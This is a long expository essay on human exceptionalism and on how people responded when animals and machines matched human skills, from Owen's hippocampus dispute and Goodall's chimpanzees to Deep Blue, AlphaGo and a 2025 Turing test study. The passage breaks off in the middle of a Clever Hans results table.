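# Human exceptionalism and capable AI: how people respond when animals and machines match human skills, and whether human status depends on being best

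## What human exceptionalism claims

Human exceptionalism is the belief that something sets humans apart from all other beings and gives them a special standing. People have held it on religious or philosophical grounds, and often without stating any grounds. Many of its best-known defences rest on the claim that humans speak, reason, do mathematics and make art, while other creatures do none of this or do it badly. Those defences are now harder to maintain, because biologists have found partial versions of many of these skills in animals, and machines outperform people at a growing number of them, from chess to proving mathematical theorems.

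How much human exceptionalism suffers when animals and machines match human skills depends on the version of the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, the most common version is that humans have distinctive capacities, and that because of them humans count morally and other animals do not. This combines a factual claim with a moral one, and in everyday talk people usually add a boast about human superiority.

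### Three claims

The *difference claim* is that humans have a trait that no other being has. The *superiority claim* is that humans are better than any other being at something that matters. The *entitlement claim* is that humans have a right to more consideration than other beings, so that when a person's interests conflict with a pig's, the person's should weigh more.

People who hold one of the three claims (difference, superiority and entitlement) tend to hold all three, but they don't have to. Humans are the only animals with a chin, for example, but nobody regards that difference as an achievement. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone alive, so the superiority claim has been false for multiplication for decades. Someone can still hold the difference claim by saying that only humans understand what a number is, or care whether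 a sum comes out right, and the calculator's speed is no evidence against that. People can also keep the entitlement claim, and no one seems to have proposed that a bookkeeper's pain mattered less once calculators went on sale.

The three claims also answer to different kinds of evidence. One good counterexample is enough to refute a difference claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists family ties, language, abstract thought, starting wars and sex for pleasure among the traits proposed as uniquely human, and finds that none is uncontroversially unique to humans. Losing a contest can refute a superiority claim if people agree on what the contest measures. No observation or contest can by itself refute the entitlement claim, which is about how people ought to act, so its critics use moral argument. In the 1970s Richard Ryder coined the word *speciesism* for giving a being more or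 less moral weight because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word popular by comparing the practice to racism, arguing that both favour one's own group on the basis of a trait that has no moral importance.

### Esteem, moral status and consciousness

"Special standing" is also ambiguous. It may mean *esteem*, the admiration and rank that a person or group gets for what it can do, or *moral status*, the degree to which a being's interests must count for its own sake. For example, someone who refrains from kicking a dog because the kick would hurt it gives the dog some moral status, while someone who refrains only because the owner would be upset gives it none.

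Philosophers make nearly the same distinction within the idea of respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Stephen Darwall argued in 1977 that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, such as her being a person, when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of her, and it comes in degrees. Darwall tied appraisal to moral character, so admiration for a skill fits better under what Hudson, another philosopher, called evaluative respect, the kind one has for a colleague who is a fine scholar. Distinguishing recognition from appraisal makes it consistent to say that everyone deserves equal respect and that some people deserve more respect than others. A chess champion who starts losing drops in the rankings, but that does not make it acceptable to perform painful experiments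 on her.

Full moral status is generally thought not to depend on talent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, philosophers who use the term hold that all beings with this status have it equally. Jeff McMahan, for example, lists intelligence, age, temperament and social circumstances among the things that supposedly make no difference to how wrong it is to kill such a being. Most people extend full moral status to infants and to adults with severe cognitive impairments. Philosophers have had great trouble explaining why these humans have it without extending it to most animals as well, and *The Grounds of Moral Status* concludes that no existing theory fully succeeds.

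Immanuel Kant gave the idea of equal status its most influential defence in the eighteenth century. He held that every person has a dignity that no rank, accomplishment or moral record can raise or lower. He rejected Thomas Hobbes's view that a man's worth is his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". On Hobbes's view, a machine that does a clerk's work for less money reduces the clerk's worth, whereas on Kant's view it reduces only her wages.

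Skill is also different from consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or pleasure. A calculator is very good at arithmetic, though there is no reason to think it feels anything, and a newborn baby can feel pain long before it learns to add. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, argued in the 1780s that what matters morally about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. If he was right, winning or losing a contest of skill has no direct bearing on moral status. People still disagree about whether any AI system has experiences, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics would not resolve that disagreement.

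### Where the skill-based version came from

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thought that a good human life must depend on the function of a human being, as the good of a flute-player depends on playing the flute. He looked for this function in what is peculiar to humans. He ruled out nutrition and growth because plants have them, and perception because horses and oxen have it, which left an active life guided by reason. This is a difference claim, and Aristotle used it to work out what is good for humans, without inferring that other creatures are worth less.

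Aristotle makes the entitlement claim in *Politics*, where he says that plants exist for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of humans, as food, clothing and tools. He bases this on the view that nature makes nothing in vain, which is about purpose and has little to do with skill. But in the same book he also ranks people by reason. He thought that those who can foresee with the mind are natural masters, while those who can follow reasoning but do not possess it themselves are natural slaves. This precedent is awkward for anyone who wants to base human entitlement on superior intellect, because if the amount of reason decides who owes what to whom, nothing in that principle prevents ranking humans against each other as well as against other species.

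Later thinkers ranked everything that exists on one scale. Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesism in everyday language*, follow the historian Arthur Lovejoy in describing this "great chain of being" as a graded continuum with humans above animals. They also found traces of such a ranking in modern English. They analysed billions of words from conversation, film, books and the internet, using a technique that maps words according to which other words appear near them. Words for humans were closer to words for concern and value than words for many other animals were. This is evidence about how people talk and write, and a speaker with those habits might still reject the ranking if asked about it directly.

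In its Christian form, the chain continued above humans through the angels to God, so believers who thought humans special did not suppose that humans had the best minds in creation. The doctrine that God made humans in his own image also separates status from ability, at least when believers understand the image as a relationship or a calling. On that understanding, human standing comes from God, and no rival can win it by performing better. A machine's skill is therefore not evidence for or against such accounts.

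René Descartes stated the skill-based version most clearly. In Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he imagined machines built to resemble people and proposed two ways to tell them from real people. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* presents the passage in French and in Massey's English translation.

Descartes's language test concerns flexible speech. He allowed that a machine might produce fitting words, such as a question about what you want when you touch it in one spot or a cry that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that varied its words enough to answer the meaning of anything people might say in front of it. His action test concerns generality. He argued that a machine might do some things as well as a person or better, but would fail at others, because every mechanical action needs its own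 special arrangement of parts, while reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in all situations. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, that one machine could hold enough such arrangements to cope with the whole of life.

Neither test requires anyone to be the best at anything. Descartes remarked that even the most stupid humans can manage the sort of conversation he had in mind. He also argued that outdoing humans at a task does not prove that something has a mind, since a clock made of wheels and springs measures time more exactly than people can with all their wisdom. He reasoned that if animals' success at particular tasks showed that they had minds, they would have more mind than any human and would do better at everything. They do not, so he concluded that their success must come from the way nature has arranged their organs. This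 last step is weak, because a creature's mind might be good at some things and poor at others, as human minds are. But Descartes had already accepted that animals and machines can beat humans at single skills, so a machine that wins only at chess does not count against his position. Present-day language models are a harder case for him because they converse on almost any subject, and flexible conversation was part of his difference claim.

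In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, from *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin attacked the difference claim but not the superiority claim. He ranked reason highest among the mental faculties and called the gap between the lowest human mind and the highest animal one immense. He wrote that an ape able to judge its own case fairly would admit that it could not solve a mathematical problem or follow a train of metaphysical reasoning. But he held that the difference "certainly is one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity and even reason appear in animals in an early form. Much of his evidence was anecdotal. For instance, he had watched an elephant at the zoo blow air beyond an object it could not reach, so that the air bounced back and pushed the object closer.

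Darwin had no occasion to consider that something else might overtake humans intellectually, but his view allows it, because it holds that humans differ from other beings only in degree. A defender of human standing who accepts this view and still relies on intellect therefore depends more heavily on the superiority claim than Descartes did. Darwin himself, however, agreed with writers who thought the moral sense was by far the most important difference between humans and animals, in a continuation of the argument that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences reprinted in 2009.

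Sigmund Freud (1920), in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, an essay first published in German in 1917, listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus delivered the cosmological blow by removing the earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin delivered the biological one by showing that humans descend from animals. The psychological blow came from psychoanalysis, which taught that much of mental life is unconscious and that the ego "is not master in its own house". Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* points out that other writers had already described Copernicus and Darwin as dealing such blows. Wounded vanity was also a convenient way for Freud to explain why people resisted his theories.

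Even so, the essay is useful because it treats two claims as one, that humans differ from animals and that they are superior to them. Freud wrote that after Darwin, man is "not different from, or better than, the animals", which denies both claims, though Darwin had denied only the first. Freud also thought that humans gained power over animals before they invented a gulf between animals and themselves, and that they based this gulf partly on an immortal soul and divine descent, which are not skills. In his three cases, nothing outperformed humans. The earth's position, human ancestry and the unconscious are all facts about humans and their place in nature, so losing to a machine would be a different kind of injury.

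### The argument from being outperformed

The worry that capable machines raise for human exceptionalism can take the form of a short argument:

1. Humans have special standing because they are best at X.
2. A machine is now better than humans at X.
3. So humans have lost that special standing.

Premise 2 is plainly true for some values of X, such as chess or multiplication. For others it is disputable, because people disagree about whether the machine is doing X at all. If a program produces a moving poem, for example, a critic may answer that poetry requires having something to express. Such a reply may correct a standard that was careless from the start, or it may be *goalpost-moving*, which means changing the standard for a skill after a non-human has met it. To tell which, we need some knowledge of what people said about the skill before the machine arrived.

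Premise 1 is more vulnerable, and how vulnerable depends on the kind of standing. It has some plausibility if standing means esteem, since people do admire winners for winning. It is harder to defend if standing means moral status, because hardly any human is best at anything. If being best at chess conferred moral status, only one living person would have had it even before computers surpassed human players. A defender can say that the champion's skill earns standing for the whole species, including people who cannot play. But then each person has standing because they belong to the species, and the defender still has to explain why someone else's talent should give it to them. Theories that base status on each individual's own attributes avoid this difficulty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* identifies theories of that kind as the main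 source of the claim that some human beings lack full moral status.

A theory can also base moral status on mental capacities without ranking beings against each other. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* observes that the capacities philosophers usually cite come in degrees. On many theories, a being needs them only to a sufficient degree, so a machine far above the threshold does not cause anyone else to fall below it. Supporters of this approach still have to justify where they set the threshold, which is not easy.

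The conclusion follows only if being best at X was the sole ground of the standing in question, and if a rival's gain is a human loss. The second condition holds for rank, because there is only one first place, but not for moral status. If a machine turned out to deserve full moral status, humans' own protections would be as strong as before. The argument is most likely to persuade someone who believes that moral status rises with mental capacity and has no upper limit. Such a person might have to place a sufficiently capable machine above humanity, assuming that the machine has the sort of mind that counts. Even then, humans would keep their own capacities and whatever status those capacities support.

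## What happened when animals and machines met standards set for humans

Arguments over whether an animal or a machine has matched a human skill usually follow the same pattern. Someone claims that a trait sets humans apart, and then an animal or a machine shows that trait or something very like it. People who held the original view can then dispute the evidence, define the trait more narrowly, treat it as less important, or accept the result.

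Suppose a writer says that only humans cook, and a zoologist then films a chimpanzee roasting a yam. The writer might dispute the evidence by claiming that a keeper staged the scene. He might narrow the definition of cooking to require following a recipe. He might say that cooking was never what made humans special. Or he might accept that humans are not the only cooks. People often try several of these responses in turn.

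Only narrowing and demoting change the standard, so only they can count as moving the goalposts. Narrowing keeps the claim that humans differ in some trait but makes it cover less, while demoting gives up that claim and bases human status on another trait. Either can be reasonable, because people rarely define a trait carefully until they meet a hard case.

### The hippocampus minor

In 1857 Richard Owen, one of Britain's leading anatomists, read a paper on the classification of mammals to the Linnean Society of London. According to the Society's *From the Archives* (2022), he admitted that humans and apes had much in common, but maintained that only the human brain had a hippocampus minor, a ridge on the floor of a fluid-filled cavity at the back of the brain. (This is not the hippocampus involved in memory.) He also claimed that only humans had two neighbouring parts, the rear or "third"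 lobe and the backward-pointing horn of the cavity containing the ridge. He therefore gave humans their own sub-class of mammals. He linked their brain to their destiny as "supreme master of this earth", so his claim of anatomical difference came with something close to a claim of entitlement.

Thomas Henry Huxley, a younger anatomist and soon Darwin's best-known defender, thought this was plainly false. In *The Brain of Man and Apes*, an October 1862 letter to the Medical Times and Gazette, he recalled that he had gone back to the specimens because Owen's paper contradicted what well-informed anatomists believed. He found all three parts in the higher apes and monkeys. He contradicted Owen in person at the British Association's meeting in Oxford in 1860, and published his case in January 1861. He offered to demonstrate the parts "on the first monkey that comes to hand". Other anatomists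 checked, and every one Huxley listed agreed with him. The geologist Charles Lyell, writing in 1863, counted at least fifteen genera of primates that anatomists had examined in England alone, most of them supplied by the London Zoo.

In *The Gorilla and the Negro*, a lecture of March 1861, Owen narrowed the definition. He granted that apes have the beginning of a hippocampus minor, but insisted that the structure "as defined in human anatomy" belongs to humans alone. He compared the ape's version to a Manx cat's stump, which is the root of a tail rather than a small whole tail. He also accused his opponent of choosing definitions to suit a conclusion, so each side thought the other was bending the terms. Both men also ranked people on the scale they used for apes. Owen called Africans the lowest variety of human, and Huxley compared the brains of supposedly higher and lower races.

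Owen gave his best argument at the British Association's Cambridge meeting in 1862. According to the printed report of his *On the Zoological Significance of the Brain and Limb Characters*, he pointed out that although apes have the bones of the big toe, zoologists treat the human big toe as distinctive because they define it by its proportions and position. He argued that the human brain could be treated the same way. He said his definition had always covered only the part of the brain that extends further back than the cerebellum, the smaller structure beneath it.

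The argument about toes is fair, since a definition can specify the form of a part as well as the part itself. But it does not justify what Owen wrote in 1857, when he called the hippocampus minor "equally peculiar" to humans without qualification. In the report of the Cambridge meeting, the passage he read aloud to defend himself ends just before that statement. Even the narrower standard had a counterexample. Owen conceded that the brain extends beyond the cerebellum in some baboons, and called this an exception that proves the rule.

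The novelist Charles Kingsley, who attended the meeting, made fun of the dispute in his children's book *The Water-Babies* (1863). He turned the ridge into a "hippopotamus" and wrote that if anyone found one in an ape's brain, it would not be one but something else.

Huxley kept his own view that humans were distinct, because he had never based it on the ridge. At Cambridge he said that the difference between humans and apes was "psychical, not physical", a matter of mind. George Rolleston, who supported him on the facts, thought Owen should have looked at the front of the brain and its folds. Both men were giving the ridge less importance. The Spectator, reviewing a later book of Owen's in October 1866, described the three brain parts as human "trade marks" and reported that some people had disliked the doctrine from the start. They wanted human dignity to depend on reason, faith or conscience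 rather than lumps of nerve tissue, and would have been happy to hear of a monkey with more hippocampi than a philosopher.

The reviewer also thought the doctrine was popular because it was easy to remember and repeat. Owen had described real differences in size. By his own measurements, a male gorilla's skull held less than 20 ounces of millet seed, while the human skulls he compared it with held 38 or more. But such quantities are hard to remember, whereas the claim that humans have a part apes lack fits into one sentence. This may be a general reason people prefer claims about a difference in kind to claims about a difference in degree, even when the evidence for degree is much better.

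Owen admitted in 1866 that ape brains have all the parts that human brains have, though in a less developed form, but he still kept humans in a separate sub-class. Eight years later, Huxley wrote in *Notes on the Resemblances and Differences in the Structure and the Development* that the controversy over ape and human brains continued, but that its subject was now "totally different". It now concerned the pattern of the brain's folds and the order in which they appear before birth. The French anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet had proposed that the folds appear first at the front in humans and at the back in apes. Huxley said he would readily accept this argument if the facts supported it. He then showed that Gratiolet had relied on one gibbon close to birth and one human foetus, and that better studies of human foetuses contradicted him.

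### Tool-making chimpanzees

Tool-making was considered uniquely human for much longer. The Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (2026) quotes an 1875 speech in which Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, asked who had ever seen one of the lower animals "construct a tool and use it". Lane Fox knew that apes throw sticks and crack nuts with stones, so he argued that humans are set apart by making tools and choosing special forms for special uses. He called this idea of man "unassailable".

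On 6 November 1960 Jane Goodall, who had recently begun observing wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in present-day Tanzania, watched two males beside a termite mound. Her notebook describes one of them pushing a piece of straw into the ground, pulling it out coated with termites, and drawing it along his lips. Gombe's chimpanzees also prepared such tools themselves. When Goodall sent the news to Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had sponsored her work, he replied, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." She published her observations in *Nature* in 1964.

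Redefining "tool" would narrow the definition, and redefining "man" would mean looking for a defining human trait other than tool-making. Leakey's last option, accepting chimpanzees as human, goes further than accepting the result, which shows only that humans are not the sole toolmakers. Chimpanzees would count as human only if making tools were all it took to be human. Leakey did not suggest disputing the evidence, and few others did, whereas arguments over apes taught to use signs were largely about what the apes had really done. According to the Institute, researchers now study tool use in dozens of species.

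Goodall's early suggestion that chimpanzees pass on "primitive cultural traditions" met more resistance. The Institute reports that other scientists criticized it heavily, which suggests that people valued culture more than tools as something only humans had.

The familiar story of Goodall's discovery may be neater than the events. Pitzer College (2018) describes an article in *Anthropological Quarterly* in which Daniel Segal, a professor at the college, disputes that her early sightings revealed a fundamental likeness between chimpanzees and humans. Segal traced the standard account to Goodall's 1971 bestseller, *In the Shadow of Man*. He compared the book with her field notes and found that she had read a later interpretation back into the first sighting. The notebook entry of 6 November does describe tool *use*, but Lane Fox had already acknowledged that in apes in 1875. Segal's findings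 don't undermine the evidence for tool-making, but they make the discovery look less sudden.

### A sonnet written from felt emotion

The machine cases begin with a standard set before any machine came near meeting it. In his 1949 Lister Oration, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no one could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had done so. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or misery at its mistakes, though merely signalling them would be "an easy contrivance".

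Alan Turing, a mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, gave the best-known reply in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and has to decide which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong about as often as when trying to tell a man from a woman in the same way.

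Turing first answered that if, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. Nobody lives by that rule, and people instead follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Jefferson could have replied that other people have brains and bodies like one's own, so inferring that they have feelings takes a smaller step than inferring that a computer does.

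Turing's second answer was an imaginary oral examination. The examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. Language models now manage such conversations easily, so they meet the part of Jefferson's standard that an examiner can check. Whether they feel anything is still unsettled, and no conversation could settle it for someone who thinks words can come without feelings behind them.

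Turing also considered why people resist the idea. One objection, which he named "Heads in the Sand", is that the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so one should hope that they cannot. He thought people seldom say this openly but that it affects most of those who consider the matter. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior, preferably *necessarily* superior, because then they cannot lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and so are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation. His explanation is a guess about motives, and it cannot show that any particular objection is wrong.

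Other objections take the form "you will never be able to make [a machine] to do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought people reached these conclusions by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each good for only one purpose. He also expected that explaining how a machine could do X would change few minds, because the method would have to be mechanical and listeners would therefore find it "rather base".

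That prediction of demotion has held up well. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, described the modern version in an early 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He calls it "Justaism", after the habit of saying that a language model is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" giant autocomplete. He complains that people confuse whether a machine truly thinks with what it will be able to do. Describing a mechanism might bear on whether the machine thinks, but it does not make the machine any less capable.

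### Chess and Go

Many people predicted in advance how well computers would play chess. The mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces a 1958 passage in which the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued in the same period. At first, the sceptics were right. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him, and won the bet ten years later. As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a machine would ever defeat the best human player.

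In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that was only a chess program would beat everyone at chess. He thought that playing at that level required general intelligence, so a program that could do it might turn down a game, saying that it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, and it had no interest in the game. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

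Hofstadter had already changed his mind. After the first match he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought chess required thought but now realised it did not. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could get round deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This is an unusually candid case of demotion, because he named the belief he was giving up. After Deep Blue's victory, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he had found the prediction far-fetched even in 1979. So at least one informed person had nothing to retract in 1997, because he had never thought that chess needed a general mind.

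Music disturbed Hofstadter more than chess did. In the same book he had speculated that programs would not write beautiful music until they had emotions as complex as ours, which is close to Jefferson's position. Then David Cope's program EMI produced mazurkas in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter played one on his piano and felt "deeply troubled". He could accept that chess was shallower than he had supposed, but he had said he would have staked his life on the speculation about music.

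Others disputed the evidence. Crocker (1997), replying to the post about Simon and Newell a few months after the match, argued that Deep Blue would probably not have got through the preliminary rounds of the world championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. He had a point under the 1958 wording, since beating the champion once is not the same as winning the title. But the objection did not hold for long, because Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was not tuned to any one opponent's style. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes how it started with only the rules of chess, mastered the game in hours, and went on to beat the best specialised programs of the day.

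Attention had meanwhile moved to Go, a board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for a machine to search exhaustively. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned plausible moves from human games, improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and then searched only the most promising lines. More than 200 million people watched its March 2016 match in Seoul, where it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

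Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place, and people now cite Move 37 as an example of machine creativity. The commentators had applied the ordinary standard for a good move, and by that standard they were wrong. Lee accepted the result and, in a comment quoted in Hassabis's article, called the match a preview of the AI era, which he now saw as "a reality arriving on our doorstep".

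Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, then sets a new standard of his own. He writes that true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just finding a new strategy within Go. He built the machine that met the old standard, and he is setting a harder target because he reached the earlier one, as engineers do. He has no evident wish to protect human pride. The same claim would be goalpost-moving if someone offered it as proof that AlphaGo had achieved nothing.

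### The Turing test in 2025

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator playing his imitation game would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. The most prominent early claim that a machine had passed came in 2014, about a chatbot named Eugene Goostman. Aaronson calls that claim false, and in this case disputing the evidence was the right response.

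In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a much better trial. They ran two randomised experiments on separate populations and pre-registered both, fixing their methods and analysis before collecting data. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which was the human. Two of the four machines were recent language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. The other two, included as baselines, were GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

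| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If interrogators cannot tell the machine from the person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. LLaMa-3.1's result did not differ significantly from that. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the people it was up against, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent Turing had forecast for the end of the century. His forecast was modest, since interrogators identified ELIZA, a very simple program, correctly 77 per cent of the time, only seven points above his figure.

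GPT-4o probably scored slightly below ELIZA because it had no persona to play, not because it was less intelligent. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), GPT-4.5 also failed without one. In an earlier online version of the test, interrogators who explained their verdicts mostly cited style of language (35 per cent) and social or emotional traits (27 per cent), rather than intelligence in the strict sense. These explanations are weak evidence of what actually swayed the interrogators, but they fit the scores. Turing partly foresaw this, as he expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away.

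*Identity from the Outside* also points out that the trials used only text, strangers as judges and conversations of a few minutes, and that judges familiar with language models were better at detecting them. Someone who now asks for an hour of questions from an expert is changing the conditions, but this isn't moving the goalposts, because passing a five-minute test was not the agreed proof of thought. Turing used the five minutes in a forecast, and his general criterion had no time limit.

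Others will say that passing the test, however long it lasts, does not prove thought. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass without thinking, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, answers that no real computer could store such a table or search it in a reasonable time. He argues that Turing offered a criterion for machines in the actual world, not a definition of thinking. The table is also a poor description of GPT-4.5, which cannot be storing every possible conversation either. But the broader doubt that good conversation requires thought is almost as old as the test, so sceptics did not invent it in 2025 to avoid an embarrassing result.

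### Aaronson's thesis and his bet

Aaronson tells the history of goalpost-moving as a comic monologue. In his telling, chess was the pinnacle of human insight until Deep Blue won, and then everyone claimed they had always known it would. Go was infinitely deeper until AlphaGo won, and then the test became a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Aaronson had bet Davis, who reviewed Hofstadter's prediction, $100 that AI would win gold by 2026. He also asked what the next goalpost should be if it took until 2030.

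He then proposed a general rule, which he only half-jokingly named the Aaronson Thesis. Under this rule, it is "only a matter of years" before an AI matches or beats the best human performance in any game or contest that has suitably objective rules, has suitably many examples of play available to an AI, and was not designed specifically to tell humans from machines. He added that an AI built on the current paradigm, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, would be enough.

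AI reached the bet's milestone before the deadline. Hassabis reports that an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini model performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. When Aaronson gave his talk, GPT-4 still struggled with such problems, and he was amazed that the standard for AI had become so high.

The thesis has also held up well, though it is harder to score. It requires machines to match the very best humans, and roughly the top twelfth of olympiad contestants win gold medals, so the 2025 result does not establish it even for the olympiad. Machines have since proved research theorems that no human had managed to prove. That is more impressive than any medal, but research is not a contest with set questions. The Turing test falls outside the thesis because Turing designed it to tell humans from machines. A machine has passed a version of it anyway, so Aaronson was more cautious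 here than he needed to be.

Aaronson's qualifications also make his thesis hard to refute. He admitted to "several weasel phrases" but still called the thesis falsifiable. "A matter of years" sets no deadline, and if machines kept losing at some contest, a defender could say that its rules were not suitably objective or that the examples were too few. The thesis would be easier to test if he had listed contests and dates, as he did with the olympiad.

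Even if the thesis is entirely true, it covers only objective contests, and Aaronson notes that people may care about other things too. A defender of human exceptionalism can accept the thesis and look for human distinction elsewhere, but should not then rely on humans staying the best in the next objective contest.

### Whether moving the goalposts is dishonest

Aaronson's monologue is funny because it has a single speaker, but the people who thought chess was the highest form of intellect in 1960 were often not the people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997. Davis had doubted the link between chess and general intelligence for years, and the experts of 1984 disagreed about it. A group can appear to change its position when different members are speaking. To show that someone argued in bad faith, we need that person's statements from before and after the standard was met, and of the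 people in these cases, only Owen and Hofstadter left a clear record of that kind.

Hofstadter had predicted that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. He later admitted he was wrong and revised his standard. Owen also revised his standard, but he maintained that he had been right all along and had merely meant something narrower, so his readers could not learn from him that the old standard had failed.

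New evidence justifies some revisions to these standards. Until the late twentieth century, every strong chess player was a human with all the other abilities humans have, so skill at chess was a reasonable sign of general intelligence. In 1997, Deep Blue showed that a machine could have that skill without the other abilities, and it was right to stop treating chess as proof of a general mind. Similarly, toolmaking became poor evidence that the maker was human once people learned that chimpanzees make tools.

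This defence also applies to humans, though. If chess does not require general intelligence, a person who plays it brilliantly has not shown general intelligence by doing so, and critics who accept this should stop citing grandmasters as evidence of what makes the human mind special. Those who discount the skill in machines but still boast of it in humans are applying a double standard, not revising their view of chess.

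One useful check is whether anyone stated the standard before the result it is now used to discount. Jefferson passes because he asked for felt emotion in 1949, so people who say today that a machine's sonnet lacks feeling are repeating an old demand. Lane Fox also passes, having conceded tool use and drawn his line at tool-making 85 years before Goodall reached Gombe. Owen fails because he qualified his claim only after Huxley had presented the evidence from apes. A late standard may still be better, as Hofstadter's new view of chess was, but whoever proposes it should explain what they learned from the failure of the old one.

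A new standard can also exclude most humans. Most people cannot write a good sonnet, let alone a concerto. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the witness declines to write a sonnet because he "never could write poetry", and nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Aaronson imagines an AI that composes 5,000 songs as good as the Beatles' hits, and expects most people to reply that the core of the Beatles' genius was aiming at something nobody had tried before, not technical execution. That may be right about the Beatles, but requiring such originality, or the invention of a game as deep as Go, as proof of a mind would exclude nearly everyone who has ever lived. People often fail even the five-minute Turing test. *Identity from the Outside* cites an earlier experiment, with GPT-4 as one of the machines, in which interrogators judged humans to be human only 67 per cent of the time.

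Owen's narrowed hippocampus standard passes this check because ordinary humans have the human form of the ridge, so the check cannot replace the question about timing. How much the check matters also depends on which claim the standard is meant to support. A claim that humans as such have a trait no machine has must rest on a trait that ordinary humans have. Someone who claims only that the best humans are still ahead can fairly point to an olympiad champion or a great composer, but that claim concerns the superiority of a handful of people and holds as long as they stay ahead.

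## How observers decide whether a non-human performance is genuine

Before people redefine a skill because an animal or a machine has matched it, they should check that the animal or machine really has it. Animal psychologists have made such checks for more than a century, and they have made two kinds of mistake. Some credited animals with thoughts the animals did not have. Others missed real abilities because they used tests that suited humans or compared the animals with an idealised human. People who test AI systems are now making the same two mistakes.

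### A horse that could not count

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans seemed able to read, spell, do sums and tell the days of the week, tapping out most of his answers with a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him in good faith. That September, the psychologist Carl Stumpf and other investigators looked for tricks and deliberate signals and found none.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst writes in *Clever Hans* (1911) that he alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the horse's failures on tiredness or confusion. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

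| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

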